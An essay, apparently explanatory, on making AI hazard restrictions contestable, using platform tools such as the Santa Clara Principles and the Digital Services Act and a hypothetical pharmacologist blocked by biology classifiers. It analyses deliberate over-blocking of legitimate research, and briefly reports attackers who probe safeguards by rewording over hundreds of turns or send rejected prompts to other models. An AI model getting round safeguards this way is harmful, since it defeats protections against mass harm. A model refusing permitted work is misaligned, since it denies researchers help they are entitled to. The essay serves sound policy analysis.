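# Platform accountability tools as models for contestable AI hazard restrictions

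## What are AI hazard restrictions, and which platform tools might make them contestable?

AI hazard restrictions are the rules developers set to limit their AI models' help with tasks that could cause mass harm, and the systems that enforce those rules. Most of them concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Developers write the rules privately and apply them to users worldwide. The restrictions also affect vaccine researchers, toxicologists and security engineers who have no harmful purpose.

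Much of the difficulty comes from dual-use requests, where the request alone doesn't show whether the user's purpose is beneficial or harmful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A developer that answers all such requests risks helping someone build a weapon, but blocking them all stops legitimate science.

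Social media companies faced a similar complaint earlier. They too wrote private rules, in their case for speech, and enforced them on users worldwide, often automatically and with little explanation. Campaigners and then legislators pressed them to publish the rules, notify users of enforcement decisions and explain them, hear appeals, report enforcement figures and accept outside review. Restricting one person involves several separate decisions, and identifying them first helps in judging whether those tools suit hazard restrictions.

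### The path of one biology question

Suppose a pharmacologist at a small company is looking for a new blood-pressure drug. She uploads papers on a venom peptide to Claude, Anthropic's AI service, and asks how to alter the molecule to make it work better as a medicine. She is using Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's publicly available models. Anthropic's help pages describe most of the stages her request could pass through. Other developers may arrange these stages differently.

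The usage policy comes first. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party copy of the text as of April 2026, contains a clause against developing biological or chemical weapons "or their precursors", including modifications that evade detection or medical countermeasures. A later entry, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, records a new version, effective 12 November 2026, with new provisions on weapons development. The older clause does not plainly cover a blood-pressure drug, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now adds that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry. The policy could still deter the pharmacologist from asking if she reads "precursors" broadly, and nobody would have a record of that.

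If she does ask, the model itself may decline. Anthropic trains Claude on a set of principles that it calls a constitution, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the aim as judgement about context rather than a memorised list of banned topics. The model might mistake an ordinary question about a toxin for a sign of bad intent and refuse it without any separate safety system being involved. From outside, it is easy to miss the difference between such a refusal and a block by a separate system. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that programmers who use Fable 5, another of its publicly available models, through its software interface receive the same "refusal" code in both cases, with a further field to identify the system responsible for a block.

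That separate system is a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and triggers blocks. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers run on every request and check everything the model reads, including stored memory, search results and uploaded files. So the pharmacologist's papers might trigger the block even if her question is unobjectionable.

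The classifier also follows its own rules, set out in a second constitution that Anthropic writes for it. This constitution sorts biology content into what the model may answer and what the classifier should catch. The company's August post describes the document but does not reproduce it. The classifier catches dual-use requests that the usage policy does not forbid, so the pharmacologist can be blocked even if she follows every published prohibition. This explains why the policy says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

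In the ordinary sense, a false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks. Hers would count, because she meant no harm and would have done none. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for cases where the classifier flags content outside its intended scope. Toxicology and molecular design are inside that scope, so by Anthropic's measure the classifier worked correctly on her request. The published false-positive rate could therefore be very low even if the classifier blocked every honest toxicologist who used the service.

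Errors in the narrower sense also happen, and Anthropic accepts some of them deliberately. It gives the classifier a safety margin, so the system also blocks content that is very likely benign. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. In the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes users who never ask about biology, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for biologists. In August, Anthropic introduced a narrower classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

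That last figure implies that about 85 of every 100 earlier biology blocks stopped requests that Anthropic now considers fit to answer. This assumes that the mix of requests stayed the same and that the new classifier still catches what the old one was right to catch, which Anthropic reports it generally does. Because the figure counts only blocks, it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistaken.

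After a block on Opus 5.5, the service usually falls back to a less capable model, Opus 5, instead of refusing outright. Anthropic promises to tell the user that the model has switched and to label the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus 5 unless the pharmacologist switches back, which may not help because her original question is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. If she turns off automatic switching, the conversation pauses after a block, and she can either reword the question or send it to Opus 5 herself.

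She may get a worse answer this way, and she may also pay for the block. Anthropic charges for biology refusals that arrive before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and notes that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. In some other categories, it doesn't charge for a block if no output has appeared. On early evidence, the fallback is also less visible than the help page suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that professional testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they had the full model or a lesser one.

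Besides restricting an answer, Anthropic can restrict the user. Under its usage policy, it may warn a user it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account. A mistake at this level can do more harm than a wrongly withheld answer because it can also cut the user off from unrelated work. The decision can also rest on someone else's conduct. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violations across the whole account, so a company whose staff share one account could receive a warning because of a single employee.

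Mistaken bans do occur. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 and 42,000 bans that the company overturned on appeal. Those totals include bans for every reason, such as creating an account from an unsupported country, so they don't isolate bans related to biology.

The remaining stage is verified access, in which the developer applies lighter restrictions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program for organisations that do legitimate research. The model it offers them can be the same one the public uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as one underlying model. Fable is available to the public with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass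 vetting.

On average, the safeguards lower performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervene. But an average over many sciences doesn't show which researchers are most affected, and the safeguards might disrupt most of a pharmacologist's working day. Verified access won't help her if Anthropic wrongly rejects her company, or if she works alone and has no organisation to apply through.

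### What contestability requires

A decision is contestable if the person it affects can learn of it, challenge it and get a reasoned answer from someone able to change it. A system can provide some of these without the others. A notice that the model has switched lets the pharmacologist know that something happened, but she also needs to know why in order to challenge it. The "Send feedback" button lets her complain. Anthropic uses those reports to narrow its safeguards, but its help page doesn't mention replying to the people who send them. A sympathetic reply from a support agent with no power over the classifier would not be enough either.

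Some things that help a blocked user do not meet the definition of contestability. Anthropic suggests rewording a blocked message and trying again, but if that works, the user has got around the decision without anyone reconsidering it. Someone probing the classifier for gaps would do the same. Verified access changes how the service treats the user from then on but leaves the earlier block unexamined. Even a classifier that is almost never wrong is not contestable if the few people it wrongly blocks cannot have the decision reconsidered.

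Who should review the pharmacologist's appeal also depends on what she wants to argue. If she thinks the classifier misread her papers, a reviewer who can see the request could settle it. If she accepts that the request was dual-use but wants the developer to trust her with the answer, somebody has to check who she is and what the work is for. If she thinks the rule is too broad and that blocking molecular design on this scale does more harm than good, she needs someone with authority over the rule. Platform tools developed mainly around complaints about individual posts and accounts.

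### The Santa Clara Principles

The Santa Clara Principles are the best-known statement of what platforms owe their users. A group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics drew them up in 2018, alongside a series of conferences on content moderation in the United States. The three principles call for companies to publish how many posts they remove and how many accounts they suspend ("numbers"), tell each affected user the reason ("notice"), and offer a meaningful opportunity for timely review ("appeal").

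A longer second edition followed in 2021, after a consultation with more than 50 organisations and individuals. Its fourteen authors include Access Now, the Brennan Center for Justice and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. By then twelve large companies had endorsed the principles, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Reddit, though endorsement creates very few enforceable commitments.

The 2021 text of *The Santa Clara Principles* keeps numbers, notice and appeal as its operational principles, written chiefly for the largest and most mature companies, and spells them out:

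- Numbers now include appeals and their success rate, the accuracy of automated tools, and demands from governments. Companies should break the figures down by the rule at issue and, if they can, by country, and publish them regularly, ideally every quarter.
- A notice should identify the content, the specific clause it broke and the way the company detected it, and should explain how to appeal. The user should be able to read it even after losing the account.
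- An appeal should go to a person or panel with no part in the original decision. The user should have a chance to add information, and should receive a statement of reasoning full enough to understand the result.

Five foundational principles for companies of every size underlie these. They cover human rights and due process, understandable rules, cultural competence (reviewers who know the language and context of what they review), openness about state involvement, and the integrity and explainability of moderation systems.

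Two of the five principles already bear on the pharmacologist's case. The due process principle permits automated removal only when a company has "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". Anthropic's safety margin does the opposite by blocking content that the company itself thinks is very likely benign. Under the principle on state involvement, companies should disclose any part governments play in making or enforcing their rules. Governments do play a part in this field. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a partnership with the US government to set up an access programme for life scientists.

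The drafters allow exceptions to the notice requirement, and give spam, phishing and malware as examples. The text does not argue for these exceptions, but the usual reason is that a careful explanation would teach a spammer how to avoid the filter next time. The company must set out the exceptions clearly in its published rules, so that the public knows which categories of people will not get an explanation. AI hazard restrictions also cover malware, so the exceptions overlap with the present topic.

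The principles are meant to help companies respect human rights and to help advocates hold companies to that, and they state that they "are not designed to provide a template for regulation". Writing them into a statute, for platforms or for AI, would use them in a way the drafters expressly did not intend.

### The Digital Services Act and chatbots

The European Union legislated anyway, in its own terms. The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online intermediaries, from internet access providers to social networks, and turns several of the same ideas into legal duties. Four of them matter most for contestability:

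- Statements of reasons (Article 17). A hosting service that removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends the service or the account, because the content is illegal or breaks the service's terms must explain itself. The statement has to cover what the service did and for how long, the facts it relied on, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground, and the routes of redress. Deceptive high-volume commercial content is exempt, which roughly matches the exception for spam in the Santa Clara text.
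- Internal complaints (Article 20). An online platform must let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. It has to reverse decisions that turn out to be unfounded and give a reasoned answer, and it may not leave the outcome to automated means alone.
- Out-of-court dispute settlement (Article 21). The user may take the dispute to any body that a national regulator has certified for the purpose. The body normally has 90 days, and up to 180 in very complex cases. It cannot bind the parties. If it finds for the user, the platform pays the fees.
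- Reporting (Articles 15, 24 and 42). Services must publish figures on their moderation at least once a year, including complaints and the error rate of automated tools. Platforms add the results of out-of-court disputes, and the very largest services report every six months.

The Act also imposes stricter duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission made ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, subject to these duties by designating it a "very large online search engine". *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reported that this was a first for an AI chatbot. ChatGPT clearly met the size threshold, since OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users for its search function, but lawyers had disagreed about whether it was a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service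 that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and a chatbot composes an answer where a search engine traditionally returns links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had urged the Commission to designate ChatGPT based on what it does for its users.

The stricter duties apply from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists them as risk assessment, risk mitigation, independent audits, data access for researchers, and transparency reporting.

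That list omits statements of reasons, complaints and out-of-court settlement, apparently because designation as a search engine does not by itself trigger those duties. Article 17 requires statements of reasons from hosting services. Articles 20 and 21 cover complaints and out-of-court settlement, and they apply to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public. The part of the Act that most clearly covers ChatGPT therefore provides for supervision of the service as a whole, with very little for an individual who is blocked.

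The Act might reach further, because one service can fall into several categories and a chatbot that stores its users' conversations might count as a host for some purposes. Even then, a fallback would fit Article 17 awkwardly, because nothing the pharmacologist wrote has disappeared and only the model that answers her has changed. Her lawyer could argue that the fallback partially suspends the service, but that reading would need testing. Article 17 applies much more clearly to a closed account, provided the host closed it over content she supplied.

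It is also unclear how far the designation extends inside ChatGPT. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function separately, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess even without a separate designation. Those risks include effects on public security and on fundamental rights, so in principle OpenAI could weigh dangerous answers against excessive blocking in its assessment. The assessment would cover users in general and would not resolve individual cases.

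Smaller chatbots face a lighter version of these requirements. *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* puts Anthropic's European user numbers well below 45 million for the six months to October 2025. Anthropic still publishes a report under the Act for certain features of Claude.ai, but notes that the official template does not always suit such a service. It regards its models' trained behaviour, including refusals, as partly outside the Act's scope. According to *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Inflection AI, another chatbot maker, accepts reports of illegal content under Article 16. A model could also come under the strict tier through its host. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission has indicated the Act could cover large AI models built into a service it has already designated.

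### Platform tools and their nearest AI counterparts

The table pairs each platform tool with its closest counterpart in AI services, using Anthropic's arrangements as the main example. Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, is the one tool in the table that neither the Santa Clara drafters nor the EU created. A pairing means only that the two have a similar place in the process.

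| Platform tool | What it involves on platforms | Nearest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Guidelines with examples of permitted and prohibited content | Usage policy; help pages that list blocked subjects; the classifier's constitution |
| Notice or statement of reasons | A message with the content, the rule and the means of detection | Fallback notice and model label; the refusal category in the software interface |
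| Appeal or internal complaint | Review by a person with no part in the first decision | Appeal form for banned accounts; email address for disputed warnings; feedback button for blocked requests |
| Chance to add information | The user explains the context of a post | Verified access, where the developer checks identity and purpose |
| Out-of-court dispute settlement | A non-binding decision by a certified outside body | No outside body in Anthropic's help pages; the closest step is review by its own Safeguards team |
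| Transparency report | Regular figures on removals, appeals and reversals | Half-yearly figures on bans, appeals and overturned bans; reports under the Digital Services Act |
| Standing independent review | Meta's Oversight Board | Outside experts whom the developer consults on classifier rules; closed review, by independent people allowed to see evidence that the user and the public may not |
| Audit and researcher access | Duties on the largest services in the EU | Independent testing of models; for ChatGPT as a search engine, audits and data access from January 2027 |

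## How do hazardous requests differ from ordinary disputed speech?

The platform tools in that table grew out of disputes like this hypothetical one. A platform removes a newspaper's photograph of a war victim under its rule on graphic violence. The newspaper appeals, and a reviewer looks at the photograph, reads the rule and restores the picture. If restoring it turns out to be a mistake, the platform can remove it again, and the harm in the meantime is probably small.

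Requests about dangerous biology or hacking differ from this in five ways that matter for contestability:

- Nobody can recall knowledge once a model has released it.
- The disputed answer often does not exist yet.
- An explanation of one block can help people evade the next.
- Harmless pieces can add up to a harmful whole.
- Serious harm is very rare but could be extreme.

Platforms already face versions of most of these problems, mainly with terrorist material, child abuse images and spam, so the difference is mostly one of degree. Hazard restrictions are unusual because a single request can raise all five problems.

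### Irreversible release

If a developer's model answers a dangerous question by mistake, the developer can close the user's account and retrain the classifier, but the user still has the answer. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls the general problem an information hazard, which he defines as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it.

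Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission might be enough for a well-prepared developer. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people already know. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search for an effective one, and anyone who singles out the most potent options shortens that search.

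A blocked user will often argue that the information is already in textbooks. If Bostrom is right about attention hazards, this argument weakens the case for a block without defeating it, because a model that picks out the relevant parts of a large literature does some of the adversary's searching. But Bostrom only catalogues the ways information can do harm. He doesn't assess how common or serious those harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so his typology can't justify any particular restriction.

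Platforms already deal with irreversible harm. After the 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, copies of the gunman's livestream kept reappearing on social media, and images of child abuse can circulate for decades. Platforms can at least recognise a copy of a known image or video and remove it again, but an AI developer cannot do the same with a laboratory method that somebody has learned.

Mistaken blocks can also do permanent harm. Restoring a post about an election does little good after the vote, and people could die if someone responding to an outbreak has to wait for an answer. Usually, though, a researcher can still use an answer that arrives a week late. A platform can often restore content in a doubtful case and see what happens, but this is risky for an AI developer because a mistaken block is usually easier to correct than the release of hazardous information.

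### Answers that do not exist yet

The reviewer of the war photograph can look at it. On Fable 5, classifiers screened each prompt before the model answered, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that a flagged prompt never reached the model. Someone reviewing such a block would have the question, and perhaps the weaker model's answer, but not the answer that the block prevented. They would have to predict that answer, and the same question can produce different answers on different attempts.

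As a result, neither the pharmacologist asking about her venom peptide nor Anthropic can show whether the missing answer would have been dangerous. A reviewer could find out what the answer would have contained by asking the full model to write it in a closed setting, but that would create the document the restriction was meant to prevent, and somebody would then have to guard it. This seems workable for a small number of important cases.

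Sometimes part of the answer does exist, because the classifiers also screen output for harmful content. The nearest platform equivalent is a filter that stops an upload before anyone else sees it, but the uploader still has the file and can show it to a reviewer.

### Explanations that help an attacker

Spam filtering has a familiar version of this problem. A spammer who learns how the filter works gets some extra spam through until the platform updates it, but the damage is small.

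The people AI developers worry about are more patient. In one internal test that Anthropic described at Fable 5's launch, an automated attacker pursued a short hacking task over 400 turns, restarting and rewinding whenever the safeguards blocked it. Such an attacker can learn something from a bare block and would learn more from one that came with a reason. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* quotes the company's view that sophisticated actors already use the dual-use nature of biology to keep "a kind of 'plausible deniability'" about their research. If a developer told such an actor that a request lacked a convincing medical purpose, the actor would presumably supply one in the next request.

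A specific explanation could also create an attention hazard. Someone who learns that the developer guards one laboratory step more closely than the steps around it may infer that this step matters. Explaining a spam filter carries much less of this risk because the spammer already knows how to send spam.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Blocking a request without explanation can signal the same thing, so a developer can't avoid the hazard by saying nothing.

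### Harmless pieces, harmful whole

Someone could ask a model fifty questions that a textbook would answer, then combine the answers into a plan that no textbook contains. Anthropic cited attacks that span many requests as one reason for keeping business customers' Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The safeguards on the latest version, Fable 5.2, also look for patterns of misuse across requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

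A block can therefore be right even if the request is harmless by itself. A reviewer who saw only that request would reverse the block, but might uphold it after seeing the whole history. Platforms face a similar problem with covert influence campaigns and with harassment campaigns in which hundreds of people each send one mild message to the same target. In both cases, they look at the accounts together. This is easier because the harm happens on the platform, where the company can see it.

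An AI developer may see only part of a hazardous exchange. In one case that Fox Business describes, a researcher wanted help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Such work can help vaccine developers, and Anthropic stressed that it was not accusing the researchers of intending harm. Anthropic blocked the request, then discovered that they were using an outside service that sent rejected prompts to another company's model. A reviewer with only Anthropic's records could not have known what the other model answered.

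### Rare and extreme losses

Most moderation mistakes on a platform are small and frequent, so the company can learn from them. If it restores a thousand posts of a certain kind and nothing bad follows, that is decent evidence that the rule was too strict. AI developers can't test their restrictions on biological weapons this way. Attacks are so rare that a year without one is little evidence about whether the rule is right, and one failure could do more harm than all the mistaken blocks combined.

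Platforms have also contributed to extreme harm. In 2018, United Nations investigators criticised Facebook for its role in spreading hatred against the Rohingya in Myanmar, where mass killings had taken place the year before. But few of the disputes that reach a platform's appeal system have stakes that high, whereas an AI developer's biology rules exist mainly to prevent extreme harm.

### Deliberate over-blocking on Fable 5

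Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it was no longer certain this was enough. It worried about well-resourced actors seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's strongest models beat specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But the test provides limited evidence about weapons, because Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

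Anthropic later explained that if it had not blocked almost all biology at launch, it would have had to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. The decision let programmers and everyone else have the model sooner, but the burden fell on biologists.

Anthropic illustrates the over-blocking with a diagram. Requests run from clearly benign on the left to clearly harmful on the right, with dual-use requests next to the harmful ones. The classifier draws a boundary along this line and blocks everything to the right of it. If the boundary sat exactly where dual-use requests begin, a dangerous request would get through whenever the classifier misjudged it slightly or the user disguised it a little. Anthropic therefore puts the boundary further to the left, and the strip between the boundary and the dual-use requests is the safety margin.

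A better classifier can tell similar requests apart, so it needs a smaller margin, and complaints about the margin are therefore complaints about accuracy. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses in detail, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the system on new data. The resulting 85% drop in biology fallbacks mostly helped people who ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. The rule itself covers dual-use subjects such as toxicology, so even a perfect classifier would go on blocking them, and a toxicologist who complains is objecting to the rule.

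Fable 5.1 kept the narrower biology safeguards and still sent life-science research to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September. In early testing in November, Fable 5.2 produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, Help Net Security reported, but it still blocked most biology research tasks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable. Even so, the improved classifier produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

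Over-blocking did more than annoy users. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported sessions that stopped mid-task, along with a joke that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If some of the users who leave are dangerous and find a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic's block has prevented little.

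Narrowing the classifier gives attackers more information. When Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology, attackers could learn almost nothing from a block about which questions were dangerous. As the classifier becomes more precise, each remaining block becomes a better hint. Honest users still gain far more from the narrowing than they lose, but it makes blocks harder to explain safely.

### A worked example

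Even when a classifier is accurate, almost every request it blocks may be harmless. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 95 | 199,998 | 200,093 |
| Answered | 5 | 9,799,902 | 9,799,907 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

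About 1 blocked request in 2,100 is harmful. The classifier is still doing useful work, because before it ran the chance was 1 in 100,000, and among the answered requests it is now about 1 in 2 million. But a reviewer who picked a blocked request at random would almost certainly be looking at an innocent one. (People who appeal are not a random sample, which could move the odds either way.)

Most of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless because harmful requests are so rare. If the same classifier screened 10 million emails, 1 million of them spam, about 84% of the emails it blocked would be spam. Even if it were improved to block only 0.2% of harmless requests, only about 1 in 210 blocked requests would be harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, it could block no more than about 1 in 105,000 harmless requests.

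The example overstates how well the classifier works in one respect, because it treats every request as a single attempt. Someone who tries 20 versions of a harmful request, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each block should do better, but a developer who notices the pattern can stop them early. This is another reason to monitor across requests and to accept a wider margin than the odds for a single request would suggest.

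### When is an answer worth releasing?

Even if only about one in every 2,100 blocked requests is harmful, whether the developer should answer them all depends on the size of the possible harm as well as its probability.

Let *B* be the benefit of the full answer compared with what the user gets after a block. Let *p* be the chance that releasing the answer causes a disaster that would not have happened otherwise, and let *H* be the disaster's size. On average, releasing the answer gains *B* and loses *p* × *H*, so it is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is less than *B*.

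Both sides of this comparison depend on what alternatives the user and the attacker have. A good fallback model reduces *B* because the user loses less when the classifier fires. *p* is smaller if an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, which is why Anthropic puts so much weight on its finding that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

To continue with invented figures, suppose that 1 in 1,000 harmful requests would lead to a disaster if the model answered. For a randomly chosen blocked request, *p* is then about 1 in 2.1 million. If the full answer is worth 100 dollars to an honest user, the break-even size of disaster is about 210 million dollars. The developer should therefore answer if the disaster would be a 100 million dollar one, where the expected loss is about 48 dollars, but not if it would be a 10 billion dollar one, where the expected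 loss is about 4,800 dollars.

Nobody knows *H* to within a factor of 100, and the worst possibilities dominate the average. Suppose the disaster would most likely cost 100 million dollars but has a 1% chance of costing a trillion. The expected loss is again about 4,800 dollars per answer, so the developer should block. If the chance of the trillion-dollar outcome is 0.01%, the expected loss falls to about 95 dollars and the developer should answer, though by a narrow margin. Two careful experts could easily disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 0.01%, and the user's request would not show which was right.

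Experience won't soon show whether the risk is low enough, either. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials pass without a disaster, we can be 95% confident that the chance per trial is below about 3 divided by *n*. If an answer is worth 100 dollars and the disaster would do a trillion dollars of damage, *p* has to be below 1 in 10 billion for the benefit to exceed the expected harm. Confirming that from experience alone would take about 30 billion answers without a disaster.

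Developers use capability tests instead, such as Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, which thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are some evidence of how much the model helps, but much weaker evidence of how many people would use that help to attack, or how many would die. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the company's next biology threshold, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have counted as reaching it.

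One weakness of the rule is that it adds up gains and losses as if both fell to the same people, when the honest user gets the benefit and strangers bear the risk. Some people would also refuse to weigh a catastrophe against a convenience, and they would block more than the rule recommends. Benefits can be extreme too. An answer that helps somebody find a drug like captopril is worth far more than 100 dollars, so a developer that considers the worst attack but only the average benefit will block too much.

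## Can a developer publish its hazard rules?

The pharmacologist can't argue that a block does more harm than good unless she knows which rule blocked her. She won't find that rule in Anthropic's usage policy, because the classifier follows its own, more detailed instructions. A hazard rule has four layers:

- The category is what the developer forbids, such as help with biological weapons.
- The boundary is a description of which subjects and kinds of help fall inside the restriction and which fall outside it.
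- The training instructions are the detailed rules from which the developer produces examples for the classifier to learn from.
- The thresholds and test prompts are the score at which the classifier blocks a request and the questions the developer uses to check that it works.

A developer can publish some of its hazard rules and keep others secret, so a reason for hiding one rule is not necessarily a reason for hiding the rest.

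### What a user and an attacker would learn

Publishing the category adds almost no risk, because anyone who wants to build a biological weapon already knows that developers forbid using their models for it. But it doesn't help the pharmacologist much, because she agrees with the ban on weapons and objects only to which requests it covers.

The boundary is far more useful to her. If the developer states publicly that it blocks molecular design, she can stop rewording her question, apply for verified access, or argue that the restriction is too wide. An attacker gains something too, but how much depends on whether the developer exempts subjects or stated purposes. If it exempts a subject, such as the interpretation of blood tests, an attacker who keeps to that subject only gets help with blood tests. If it exempts a stated purpose, such as vaccine research, he only has to claim that purpose.

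Instagram allowed bare nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness, but an automated system removed one such post anyway. Facebook (2021) told the Oversight Board that it couldn't train its systems to ignore every post mentioning breast cancer, because some people used those words to confuse or evade the systems. It kept the exemption public and developed another model to recognise nudity in a health context. An AI developer could likewise publish an exemption for medical work and train its classifier to check whether the rest of the request fits it.

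The training instructions are harder to publish. They have to be specific enough to generate training examples, so they may well name particular organisms, compounds or laboratory steps. An attacker could learn from them what the developer's experts consider most dangerous, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard. But a toxicologist who read the instructions might find a mistake that no single appeal would reveal, such as a clause that treats every venom peptide as a potential weapon. The detailed exemptions Anthropic wrote for Fable 5 in August look like the easiest part to release, although a very precise exemption also shows where the block begins.

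Publishing thresholds would do little to help the pharmacologist. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.3. Knowing that number doesn't help her unless she also knows her question's score, and even then she wouldn't know why it received that score. The number alone wouldn't help an attacker much either, but if the service also showed him his scores, he could adjust his wording until the score fell below 0.3.

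Test prompts are more sensitive. Some are hazardous questions in themselves, and an attacker could use them to practise disguising requests on a similar classifier. They also lose their value as tests once they are public, because they can end up in training data. A later classifier may then pass without being any better at catching new requests.

### What the developers publish

Anthropic publishes the category and much of the boundary. Its August post named subjects on either side of that boundary, such as virology and lab results. The post left out the training instructions, and its diagram of the classifier boundary has no numbers, so readers can see that the safety margin shrank but not where the threshold lies.

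OpenAI gave a fuller account of its boundary in 2025. The system card for GPT-5, a technical report released with the model, sorted sensitive biology into weaponisation, high-risk dual-use work and low-risk dual-use work. High-risk work included practical help such as laboratory protocols, while low-risk work meant general explanations. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, similarly separates general information from detailed, actionable steps, and illustrates its rules with sample conversations. The pharmacologist could guess from these documents that asking how a venom peptide lowers blood pressure would be safer than requesting a protocol, but she still could not see the full instructions behind OpenAI's monitors.

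OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies other people's rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes how it takes a written policy and returns a label for a post, with an explanation. Anyone can therefore test how such a model interprets a policy, but such tests don't reveal the policy OpenAI applies to biology.

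Google's public rules are more general. The December 2024 version of its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans dangerous and illegal activities but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. A toxicologist could not tell from this wording whether her question would qualify. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards, but not which questions those safeguards block.

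### Meta's secret list

The closest platform precedent is the list of terrorist, hate and criminal groups that Meta bans, which the company, then called Facebook, kept secret. Meta also restricts what everyone else may say about these groups. Users could read the policy but not the names it covered, so they could lose a post for praising somebody without knowing that the person was on the list.

The Oversight Board objected in January 2021, in a case about a quotation wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels. It recommended that Facebook publish the list or at least give illustrative examples. Such recommendations do not bind the company. The Board repeated this one in a ruling, reproduced in the legal database CYRILLA, about a post on the imprisonment of the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan. That case showed another drawback of secrecy. Facebook had an internal exception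 that let users discuss the prison conditions of people on the list, but lost track of it in 2018 when it moved to a new review system. Users couldn't point out the mistake because they had never seen the exception.

Facebook published more about the boundary but still withheld the names on the list. In June 2021 it explained that the list had three tiers with different speech restrictions, and it told the Board that it had added definitions of key terms to the public policy.

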